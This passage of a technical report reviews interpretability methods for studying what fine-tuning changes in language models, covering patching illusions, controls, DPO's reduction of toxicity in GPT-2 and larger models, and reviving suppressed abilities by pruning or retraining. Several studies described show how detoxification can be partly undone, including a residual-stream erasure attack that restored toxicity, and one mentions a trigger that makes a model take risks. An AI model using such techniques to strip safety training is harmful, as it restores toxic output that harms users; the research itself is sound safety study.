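Patching a whole layer replaces all of its activations, so researchers often patch only one direction. They usually find this direction by training it until patching it produces the desired answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. Normally, the output comes entirely from the third value. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction that mixes the first two values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch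 produces this output only by using variation in the first value to activate the second, but the result could wrongly suggest that the network stores its input along the patched direction.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the name task. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the logit difference. They also found a more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. By contrast, a direction trained in the residual stream passed the same checks.

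If someone trains a direction in the base model until patching it produces the fine-tuned behaviour, they could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning rewired existing components. The base model may seem to have had the necessary component already, but the trained patch could have created the pathway itself.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check for a disconnected part also rejects sound directions. They apply it to the toy network's third hidden value, which carries the input to the output, and the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8. But it falls only because they leave the direction shorter after removing its disconnected part. If we rescale the direction to length 1, as an ordinary patch requires, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same correction, because only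 one direction in this network affects the output. So the toy network can't show whether the check works in larger models.

They also object to the evidence from GPT-2, because the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. A logit difference can halve without changing the answer, as when the right answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because three components of that strength could together change the answer. Reporting both the change in logit difference and how often the answer changes is easy, and it shows which kind of effect a patch had.

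A newer check avoids much of this dispute by comparing a trained direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If one part moves the answer by 3 and the whole moves it by 1, the rest must move it by about −2. On film reviews, directions trained just before the output in six small models had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of the whole state. Training them to match the total effect, instead of rewarding larger effects, removed most of the excess. A direction that has a larger effect than the whole state is therefore not stronger evidence for a mechanism. Even the sound direction in GPT-2's residual stream had a somewhat inflated effect by this standard, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole stream.

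### Unnatural states

Patches can also put a model into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common interventions do this. Sometimes this makes no difference, but it can also trigger hidden pathways, and the paper offers no general method for telling when it is harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) identifies one obstacle to finding such a method, which is that nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

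Combining components from the base and fine-tuned models can also give misleading results. Fine-tuning can change how one component writes a signal and how another reads it, so a fine-tuned component may misread the base model's signal even if both models do the same computation. If inserting a base component removes the new behaviour, the fine-tuned component it replaced may have been essential, or the hybrid may not work properly. The tester can check whether the hybrid still predicts unrelated text about as well as the two original models. The evidence that the replaced component was essential is also stronger if the hybrid returns to the base model's specific answers than if it only stops giving the fine-tuned ones.

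Another option is to move the activation gradually toward the donor's value, for example a quarter of the way at a time. A sudden collapse partway would suggest that the hybrid has broken. Going beyond the donor's value is risky because the proportional responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured levelled off there.

### Controls

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends patching unrelated states as a control. For a comparison of two models, the main controls are:

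| Control | Procedure | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random components | Repeat the test on many random sets of the same type, size and layer | How much effect to expect from any disturbance of that size |
| Own activations | Copy a model's activations back into the same model on the same prompt | Any change in the output points to an error in the code |
| Second training seed | Fine-tune the base model again with the same data but different random choices | Which internal changes recur and which vary by chance |
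| Model without the capability | Run the test on a similar model that never learned the task | Whether the test itself can produce the apparent capability |

Comparing against random components matters because small effects are common. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites studies in which many heads and layers could be removed from transformers with little loss. Large effects can be misleading too. Kadu and colleagues found a tenfold advantage for patching two sites together, but the threshold for the top 5% of random directions was typically a sevenfold to elevenfold advantage, depending on the model and task.

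Matching only the number of components may not be enough, because some heads have much larger effects than others. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most like the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets didn't help to identify the backup heads (average AUC 0.40), so the backups responded to the loss of the name movers in particular. When swapping weights between models, it also makes sense to match the weights by how much fine-tuning changed them, since swapping weights that barely changed will rarely have any effect.

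Copying a model's own activations back into it tests only the code. To test the method, the tester can copy activations from another prompt with the same answer, which shows how much ordinary variation affects the result. The code should also pass a positive test. If the final residual stream, the last rescaling step and the output matrix all come from the other model, the result must match that model's output.

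A second training run helps separate the cause of one model's behaviour from the usual effect of its training. Suppose both runs remove a behaviour, but only one silences a particular head. Silencing that head may still be why that model lost the behaviour, but the same training can also remove it in another way. If a released model's training data are secret, an outside tester can only approximate a second run.

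A model without the capability is most useful as a control for tests that involve training, because the training may teach the capability rather than reveal it. To test whether a model has suppressed its French, the control could be a similar model trained only on English. If that model picks up French just as quickly, the return of French in the fine-tuned model is not evidence that the ability had survived. Training such a control can take a lot of compute. Randomising the weights of the layer under test, as Makelov and colleagues did, takes less, but it only checks whether the method can succeed without anything that layer has learned.

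## Testing a suppression claim by ablation and patching: the case of toxicity

GPT-2 learned from web pages, and it continues some prompts with insults or swear words. Fine-tuning can make it much less toxic. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) explained this as suppression, meaning that the neurons that promote toxic words remain after fine-tuning but are less active. A later study tested this explanation in four models and found that the most toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of the drop in toxicity.

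### Direct preference optimisation

Both studies used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Let P be the probability that the model being trained gives the preferred continuation, divided by the probability that the original model gives it. Let N be the same ratio for the rejected continuation. Training minimises the loss −log σ(β log P − β log N), where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred continuation becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63 when β is 0.1.

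Lee and colleagues built 24,576 such pairs from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one while a classifier steered it towards toxic text. They tested the model on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke very toxic continuations. The average toxicity score, assigned by an automatic classifier, fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

### The evidence for dampened neurons

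To find the neurons responsible for toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer to separate toxic from harmless comments. They picked the 128 MLP neurons whose write directions were most similar to the probe's. The top ones promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one neuron's write direction from the base model's last layer lowered the toxicity score to 0.305, so this direction can affect toxicity. But other components can write along the same direction, so the result doesn't show how much that neuron contributes.

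DPO barely changed the weights of these neurons. Their write directions, like every other set of weights in the model, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals (1 means the same direction). But the average activations of the top toxic neurons dropped. Lee and colleagues traced this to a shift in the residual stream, which no longer matched those neurons' read directions as well.

The shift came from tiny changes in many earlier neurons. Most of these neurons are nearly inactive on any given token, and GPT-2's activation function gives them a slightly negative activation instead of zero. DPO moved their write directions opposite to the shift, so multiplying by a negative activation produced a change in the direction of the shift. If 10,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1 and each write direction moves by 0.01 against the shift, each neuron adds only 0.001 to the shift,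 but together they add 10. The changes add up this way only if they mostly point in the same direction, because random changes would largely cancel.

Lee and colleagues didn't find this pattern in the earlier neurons of Llama-2-7B. Its neurons are gated, so each activation is the product of two factors, and both factors had fallen for the toxic neurons.

They then tried to restore the toxicity. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, multiplying the read directions of just seven toxic neurons by 10 raised the toxicity score to 0.458, slightly above the base model's. In the fine-tuned Llama 2, forcing open the gates of eight neurons raised the score from 0.138 to 0.217, about a third of the way back to the original 0.359.

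This is good evidence that the toxic neurons still work, so the model hasn't lost the ability to write toxic text, but it is much weaker evidence that their lower activations explain the drop in toxicity. When a neuron's input is positive, multiplying its read direction by 10 makes its activation at least 10 times as large. If DPO had lowered a neuron's activation from 0.10 to 0.06, this intervention would raise it to at least 0.6, six times its original value. At that level, the neuron might produce toxic text even if it normally contributed very little. A fairer test would restore the activation to 0.10.

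### Patching only the toxic neurons

Dampening a component explains a change in behaviour only if the component contributed enough to that behaviour before fine-tuning. Suppose the toxic neurons supply 10% of the signal for toxic words and DPO halves their activations. The signal then falls by 5%, and something else must explain the rest of the change.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) measured the toxic neurons' contribution directly. The paper corrects the earlier account, and Lee, who proposed that account, is a co-author. The team trained GPT-2 Medium and three larger models with DPO on the same pairs. In each base model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO and let the rest of the model run as usual. The averages came from 20 generated tokens for each of the same 1,199 prompts.

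This tests whether dampening these neurons is sufficient to explain what DPO did. If it is, the patched base model should be about as harmless as the fine-tuned one.

| Model | Base model | After DPO | Base model with 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
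| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

The scores come from a different classifier from the one Lee and colleagues used, so only the comparisons within each row matter. The paper also gives a second figure for Mistral after DPO, 0.221, which would raise Mistral's share to 18%.

The toxic neurons matter more than most. The 256 patched neurons are only 0.26% of GPT-2 Medium's 98,304 MLP neurons, but they account for 24% of the drop in toxicity. Still, something else must explain about three quarters of the drop, even in GPT-2, where dampening was first proposed as the explanation.

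The exact share depends on how it is measured. Two earlier versions of the study estimated it from changes in the toxic neurons' output along a probe's direction. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* estimated 31.8%, and *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* estimated 4.9%. All of these figures leave most of the drop unexplained.

The patch has weaknesses too. Self-repair in later layers could hide part of its effect. The patch also holds each neuron at a constant value, whereas activations normally vary from token to token. A good control would set the same neurons to their average activations in the base model, because any drop in toxicity would then come from holding them constant. Yang and colleagues' results don't include this control.

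### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each MLP neuron writes along the probe's direction before and after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons shifted away from toxicity, and the others shifted towards it. They divided the neurons that shifted away into four groups, by whether the neuron's write direction points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. The sign of the activation matters because a neuron with a negative activation writes the opposite of its write direction.

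| Write direction | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Falls | Adds less toxicity |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Rises | Adds less toxicity |
| Toxic | Negative | Falls | Opposes toxicity more |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Rises | Opposes toxicity more |

They patched these groups into the base model one after another, starting with the two that add less toxicity:

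| Model | After DPO | Two groups that add less toxicity | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.465 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.307 | 0.138 |

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. This shows that changes spread over half of the MLP neurons are enough to reduce toxicity roughly as much as DPO does.

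The patching result is weaker evidence that DPO works this way, because Yang and colleagues chose which neurons to patch by the direction in which they had changed. If DPO had shifted every activation at random, about half of the neurons would still have moved away from toxicity, and patching only those would probably have lowered the toxicity score. This possibility is worth taking seriously because they found almost no correlation between a neuron's alignment with toxicity and the change in its activation. Patching only the neurons that had moved towards toxicity raised the score in all four models, to 0.853 in GPT-2.

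Two controls would help. One is to patch all MLP neurons at once to measure the net effect. The other is to fine-tune the base model on unrelated text, select the neurons that move away from toxicity, and patch those. If the score falls as far as it does when the four groups are patched, we can learn little about DPO in particular from those groups.

The patch also fails to reproduce a side effect of DPO. DPO made Llama worse at predicting Wikipedia text, raising its perplexity from 7.0 to 14.7, while the four-group patch left perplexity at 7.0. So the patched and fine-tuned models aren't equivalent, even though their toxicity scores are similar.

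Yang and colleagues also edited the base models without using information from the fine-tuned ones. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, each in the direction away from toxicity. In every model, this lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO did, so very small changes can be enough if they are coordinated.

A high cosine similarity can hide meaningful changes for the same reason. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 differ by about 14% of that length. A difference that is negligible in one neuron may matter when thousands of neurons change in a coordinated way.

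### Suppression, strengthening or rewiring?

DPO clearly suppressed toxicity in the sense that the old ability remained, at least in the models where Lee and colleagues brought it back. The mechanism that now keeps toxicity down is less clear. Of Yang and colleagues' four groups of neurons, two add less toxicity than before, which fits dampening, and two oppose it more, which is strengthening.

The patching scores suggest that the balance between dampening and opposition differs between models. Patching the two dampened groups alone reproduces 98% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 62% in Gemma and 63% in Mistral, but only 12% in Llama. Adding the opposing groups brings Llama to 85%, so DPO may have worked there mainly by strengthening the groups that oppose toxic words.

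However, the order of patching could also explain Llama's result. Its four groups are about the same size and contribute about equally along the probe's direction, but the four successive patches lowered the score by 0.008, 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113. The models always chose their most likely next token. If a swear word is initially much more likely than any alternative, the early patches can narrow the gap without changing the output, and the score then drops only when a later patch makes another token more likely. Patching the opposing groups first would show whether they are really more important. The 256 toxic neurons need the same check, because they might matter more once the other changes are in place.

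The change that Lee and colleagues describe in GPT-2 can also be described as rewiring, by the definition used here. In their account, earlier neurons write along slightly different directions, which changes their effect on the toxic neurons, although each of the thousands of connections involved changed very little. To test this, one could copy only the changed write directions into the base model. If the toxic neurons become less active and toxicity falls, these changed connections are sufficient to cause at least part of the effect.

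A similar test can show why the opposing neurons became more active. It applies a neuron's read weights from the base model to the fine-tuned model's residual stream. If the neuron's activation is still higher than in the base model, changes in earlier components caused the increase. If the increase disappears, it came from changes to the neuron's own read weights.

Another sensible test is to undo the shift in the fine-tuned model. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) did something close to this as an attack in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. After each layer, they calculated the average difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations on toxic text, then removed that direction from the fine-tuned model's residual stream. In GPT-2 Medium after DPO, toxicity rose from 0.224 to 0.315, or 31% of the way back to the base model's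 0.513. In Gemma-2B, it moved only 2% of the way back.

If DPO worked mainly by adding the same shift to every input, undoing the shift should have restored more of the toxicity. However, the attack sets the residual stream's value along the direction to zero. Replacing that value with the base model's average would be a cleaner test.

Sepahvand and colleagues also found that DPO changed activations most in the neurons whose write directions were most toxic or most anti-toxic. This fits a mixture of dampening and strengthening better than either alone. It is also compatible with the near-zero correlation that Yang and colleagues reported, because they included all neurons, most of which are only weakly aligned with toxicity.

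### Localised or spread out?

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, Chaudhury copied activations from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its base model, one layer at a time. This made the base model favour the preferred answers more, and the effect was concentrated in the middle layers. At one of those layers, four directions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the effect.

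This is consistent with a change spread over many neurons, because thousands of tiny changes in earlier layers can add up to one clear shift in a middle layer's activations.

The small effect of the late layers suggests that part of the larger middle-layer effect may come from combining two models. Copying a late layer's whole residual stream from the tuned model into the base model should give almost the same result as running the tuned model, because the base model has little computation left after that layer. The study also covers only one pair of models, and Chaudhury says the tuned one was made by supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to DPO.

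### Other preference-training methods

DPO is one of several methods that train on preferences, and they may not all change a model in the same way. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using probes and feature dictionaries shared by the two versions of each model. DPO tended to rotate features that both versions shared. ORPO, which adds a penalty for rejected answers to ordinary fine-tuning, tended to weaken them. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, left them mostly intact.

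Sinha and colleagues point out that they did no ablation or patching, so these results only offer candidates for further tests. They also trained only the attention weights, so preference training couldn't have moved the MLP neurons' write directions in their models, though it did in Lee and colleagues' GPT-2.

In Llama and Qwen, ORPO greatly reduced the activation of the feature that Sinha and colleagues tracked, but this may be a symptom of general damage to the models rather than suppression of the feature. Llama's average score on a general chat benchmark also fell from 6.33 to 2.12, and Qwen's fell from 7.35 to 5.41. In SmolLM3, where the score barely changed, the feature stayed about as active as before.

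## Removing a wrapper and reviving the old behaviour

If fine-tuning has put a wrapper over an intact ability, removing the wrapper should bring the old behaviour back, as should a little training on the old task. DPO, by contrast, reduced toxicity through small changes in thousands of neurons.

### Capabilities and wrappers

Jain and colleagues divide every input into an instruction and the data it applies to. In "count the a's in bacab", the data are "bacab" and the right output is 2. By their definition, a model has the capability to count a's if, for every input with that instruction, a linear readout of its activations at some layer gives the right count. A model can therefore have the capability and still answer wrongly, for example by computing 2 in its fourth layer and then printing 3. The definition applies only to a stated range of inputs, just as we say an 8-bit adder can add even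 though it fails on larger numbers.

Suppose the old capability computes f(x), and fine-tuning adds a function g that turns this result into the new answer, g(f(x)). If g(f(x)) is right on all the fine-tuning examples, the old capability is relevant to the new task. It is strongly relevant if g(f(x)) is also right on the task's other inputs, and weakly relevant if it isn't. For a model that has to continue film reviews in the same tone, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant. Spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, because they can also appear in praise, as in "not bad".

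The function g is the wrapper. Jain and colleagues found wrappers mainly where the old capability was weakly relevant, and could often trace them to specific neurons or layers in the second half of the model.

### Counting b's by counting a's

In the main version of the counting task, the old letter is a, the new one is b, and every fine-tuning string contains exactly one more b than a. The easy solution is the wrapper g(n) = n + 1, where n is the number of a's. A model using this wrapper would still answer 5 when given a string with four a's and nine b's.

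Jain and colleagues first trained a six-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on several tasks with strings of letters, including counting. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked about a's, and the model got only 27% of its b counts right. In another, half asked about a's and 30% about b's, and the model counted both almost perfectly. They treat the first model's old capability as weakly relevant and the second's as strongly relevant.

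They then fine-tuned the first model on strings that all followed the pattern, using the middle of three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The model counted b's correctly on 100% of new strings that followed the pattern and 0% of strings that didn't, as g(n) = n + 1 predicts. On strings without the pattern, its accuracy at counting a's fell from 100% to 17.5%, so the old ability seemed to be mostly gone. When the fine-tuning strings didn't follow the pattern, the same model learned to count b's properly, with 99.8% accuracy.

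The second model could already count b's, but this didn't fully protect it from the shortcut. After training on strings that all followed the pattern, its accuracy at counting b's on other strings fell from 99.9% to 19.6%. When a fifth of the training strings broke the pattern, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

### Pruning the wrapper

Pruning deletes some of a model's weights or neurons by setting them to zero. To choose which ones, Jain and colleagues measured the fine-tuned model's loss on the old task and multiplied each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Deleting a weight lowers the loss by roughly this product, so deleting a weight of 2 with a slope of 0.3 should lower it by about 0.6. They deleted the neurons with the largest products in a single step, without further training.

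After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons revived the ability to count a's, and accuracy at counting b's fell. Jain and colleagues also tested transformers compiled with Tracr, a program that translates a chosen algorithm directly into weights. In one of these, deleting a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by over 60%. The pruned model still gave many different counts, so it wasn't just repeating one common answer.

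However, Jain and colleagues chose which neurons to delete in order to improve performance on the old task. With thousands of neurons to choose from, such a search could build a solution instead of uncovering one that was already there. Ten deletions in one step probably can't create a letter counter from nothing, but they could correct an answer that is too high by one. Deleting a neuron that already raised the output before fine-tuning might work as well as deleting the wrapper. The result is good evidence that the count of a's survived, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning added the deleted neurons' function.

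To check whether pruning itself creates the ability to count a's, the tester can apply the same pruning rule to a similar model that can count b's but never learned to count a's. To check whether the deleted neurons are the wrapper, the tester can restore their base weights instead of setting them to zero. If fine-tuning barely changed these neurons, restoring their weights will do almost nothing, and the wrapper must be elsewhere.

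Some wrappers block the old result instead of using it. Jain and colleagues took models that could already count b's and fine-tuned them at the highest learning rate on strings without the pattern. These models did not need the count of a's, but pruning partly revived it. The paper calls the pruned neurons an "inhibitor". In this report's terms, this is suppression by a canceller.

### Looking for the old count directly

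Jain and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each layer to read the count of a's. In most of the fine-tuned models, the probes were about as accurate at each layer as in the base model. Accuracy dropped clearly only when the old capability was weakly relevant and the learning rate was higher.

Sometimes a different prompt was enough to show that the old ability remained. In one experiment, a model learned three commands for counting a's, and fine-tuning then taught it to count b's in response to only one of them. The model stopped counting a's when given that command. If it had seen enough b counts in pretraining, it still counted a's perfectly when given either of the other two.

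In the compiled counting model, researchers can follow the change in attention because they know which head attends to a's. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the head still attended to the a's and not the b's. At a higher rate, it attended to both when the training strings didn't follow the pattern, but barely attended to the b's when all of them did. The latter result fits a model that still counts a's and adds a constant.

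Another compiled model fits rewiring better than a wrapper. Its first block sorts the letters in a string, and its third picks out the fifth largest. Jain and colleagues then trained the model to pick a letter of a different rank. At the lowest learning rate, the sorting survived, the last step read a different position, and accuracy reached 91%. Rates 10 and 100 times higher disrupted the sorting, and accuracy was only 29% and 53%, respectively. At 1,000 times the lowest rate, accuracy reached 99%, presumably because the model had learned a new method.

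### Reverse fine-tuning

Reverse fine-tuning means training the fine-tuned model on the old task and counting the steps until the behaviour returns. Jain and colleagues used a lower learning rate than in the original fine-tuning, to make it harder for the model to learn the task from scratch. As a control, they took a model that had learned to count b's but not a's, and trained it to count a's.

Models with a strongly relevant capability took between 100 and 1,000 steps to count a's well again, and models with a weakly relevant one took about 3,000. The control took about 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. The difference from the control is therefore large in the strong case but modest in the weak one, where the wrapper hypothesis matters most. The control may have reused its mechanism for counting b's. If so, the comparison understates how much of the old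 ability survived in the other models.

They also tried to remove the old ability more directly, by training models to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning revived the old counts in these models about as quickly as in the others.

Retraining a model on an old task can teach the task again as well as revive it. For factual knowledge, *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by retraining on half of the old facts and testing the rest. The facts concern invented people, so learning one person's birthplace doesn't reveal another's. Accuracy on the old facts had dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new task. It recovered on the facts left out of the retraining, and the paper concludes that most of the knowledge had survived. This design doesn't work for a skill such as counting,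 where practice on some strings helps with all of them, so testing a skill requires a control model.

### Twists in children's stories

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with 91-million-parameter models that write short children's stories. The prompts list features such as "Twist" or "Foreshadowing", and the models learn to include them. The team tried to remove twists in three ways. In "filtering", they trained the model only on stories without a twist. In "randomisation", they also added the "Twist" label to some of these stories, and in "mix and match", they replaced the "Foreshadowing" label with "Twist".

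They then trained every model on stories with twists. The control model had seen no such stories in pretraining. A classifier with an accuracy of 92% judged what share of the generated stories had a twist:

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Randomisation, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
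| Mix and match, higher learning rate | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, lower learning rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Randomisation, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Mix and match, lower learning rate | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control that never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two randomisation models offer the fairest comparison because they started at the same 12% as the control. They were ahead of it after 30 and 300 steps, but by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. A tester who checked only then would have found no sign that anything had survived. The model filtered at the lower learning rate hardly tests revival, since it was still writing twists 69% of the time.

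The percentages are noisy. All but one are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. If so, the difference between 44% and 31% after 30 steps is seven stories against five. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

Probes could still detect whether a story had a twist almost as accurately as in the base model, and more accurately than in the control, but recognising a twist is only part of being able to write one.

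In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used a stricter control, in which all the models behaved alike before retraining. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on texts in both languages, until almost no difference remained. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the same outputs.

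When all three models then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the others. The model that started from random weights was about as slow as the English-only one. The same thing happened when the old skills were multiplication and division. Because the outputs matched at the start, the faster learning must have come from something that survived in the weights.

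### When revival fails

If pruning doesn't revive the old behaviour, the ability may be lost, the circuit may be rewired, or the wrapper may be spread over too many neurons. Retraining can help separate these cases because it can also reverse rewiring. In the disconnected toy model, for example, it can raise the reader's weight from 0 back to 3, which no deletion can do. If retraining revives the behaviour much faster than in the control, rewiring or a spread-out wrapper is more likely than loss. If retraining is no faster than in the control, loss becomes the best explanation.

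The learning rate affects how much of the original capability survives fine-tuning. In the compiled counting model, retraining revived the count after fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01, but not at 0.1. In the story models, the higher rate also removed somewhat more of the information that probes could read. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely changes underlying capabilities, but their main experiments used a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate. Longer training can also remove capabilities that survive at first, so the conclusion may not hold for long fine-tuning or high learning rates.

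### Localised changes in larger models

Larger models can also learn shortcuts that researchers can partly remove. Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on questions and answers from a maths test, so that the models could score well from memory. They then looked for neurons whose base activations would lower the inflated scores without hurting models that hadn't seen the test. They found about 5,000, just over 1% of the MLP neurons. The table gives the results for Llama:

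| Fine-tuning data | Test accuracy | Accuracy with base activations in the selected neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| General instructions | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| The test's official practice questions | 35.0% | 28.5% |
| Half the test questions, seen once | 40.5% | 27.0% |
| Half the test questions, seen five times | 80.0% | 30.2% |

The patch removed 81% of the gain from training on the test questions five times, but only 39% of the gain from training on the practice questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute the 39% drop to familiarity with the question format. This is plausible because the model trained on practice questions kept a gain of 10 points and had also improved by 7.9 points on a separate maths dataset.

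Using the base model's activations makes it less likely that the patch creates a new ability. But the search selected neurons for producing exactly this pattern of drops, so results on similar models are weaker evidence than they appear. Released models are a better test. Patched scores ranked them almost the same way as a more trusted benchmark, with a correlation above 0.95. Patching random sets of neurons of the same size in the models trained on the test would show how specific the effect is.

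*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) found an even smaller shortcut in a film-review classifier. The training data linked an actor's name to negative reviews, and the classifier learned to use the name. Path patching traced most of the effect to the first MLP layer and a few late attention heads. When the researchers patched the activations for that name into reviews that mentioned a random actor, much of the bias appeared in those reviews too. Recognising the name is a weakly relevant capability because it helps only while the link holds.

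A simple change can also be spread across many neurons. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of pieces that each read along one direction and write along another. The largest piece is called the top singular component. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 on new facts, and its recall of old facts dropped. Subtracting the top component of the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts. Subtracting a random piece of the same size had no effect.

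Palit and colleagues explain this as a shared shift towards the new answers. Suppose the right answer to an old question has a logit of 5, other old answers have 3, and the new answers have 2. If fine-tuning adds 4 to the logits of all the new answers, they rise to 6 and exceed the right answer's logit, even though the right answer still ranks above the other old ones. Removing the shift gives the right answer the highest logit again.

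This edit avoids the main weakness of pruning because it does not use the old facts to choose what to remove. It also lowered recall of the new facts, so part of its effect could come from undoing the fine-tuning. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited version at the same accuracy on new facts. In a smaller transformer, a higher learning rate deepened the temporary drop in recall of old facts, but recall still recovered as the model learned the new ones. A large drop after aggressive fine-tuning therefore does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

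Studies of LoRA, a method that keeps the base weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, have found similar results. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) looked for large directions in the fine-tuned weights that resemble none in the base model. Shrinking these "intruder dimensions" in Llama 2 7B greatly reduced forgetting, with little effect on the new task. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) found that intruder dimensions appear once the update exceeds a certain strength, and that layers predicted to be above this threshold accounted for up to 240 times more of the forgetting than layers below it. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA additions were trained on scrambled maths explanations. Their largest directions caused most of the harm, and keeping only smaller ones recovered maths performance.

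In some cases, fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream regardless of the text. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned one layer of Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on tasks such as always choosing the safer of two options. The vectors the LoRA layer added on training examples and on a passage about the battle of Trafalgar lay almost along a single line. Training a constant vector directly worked about as well as LoRA on most tasks.

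This resembles adding 1 to the old count, but the vector doesn't act on a finished result as a wrapper does. For the safer-option task, the best layer was the 22nd of 46, so many later layers could still respond to the vector. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector represents a general concept, such as caution, that existing circuits already use. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) similarly attributes forgetting in instruction tuning mainly to a change in which task an input activates, while the ability to do the old task remains.

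A constant vector may do more than strengthen what the model already did. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that such vectors gave most of the maths gains of full reinforcement learning. The paper treats this as evidence that training amplified existing features, but it assumes that a vector can't create new ones. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, however, a constant vector made the model take risks only when a trigger was present. The effect disappeared when they restored the base model's attention queries, so the vector probably worked by changing what later heads attended to, which would be closer to rewiring than to strengthening.

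## Telling suppression from loss

In the English-French model described earlier, fine-tuning first suppressed the model's French and then gradually destroyed it. Luo and colleagues studied this change most closely in an artificial language, where they knew exactly what the model had to represent.

### A grammar with deleted rules

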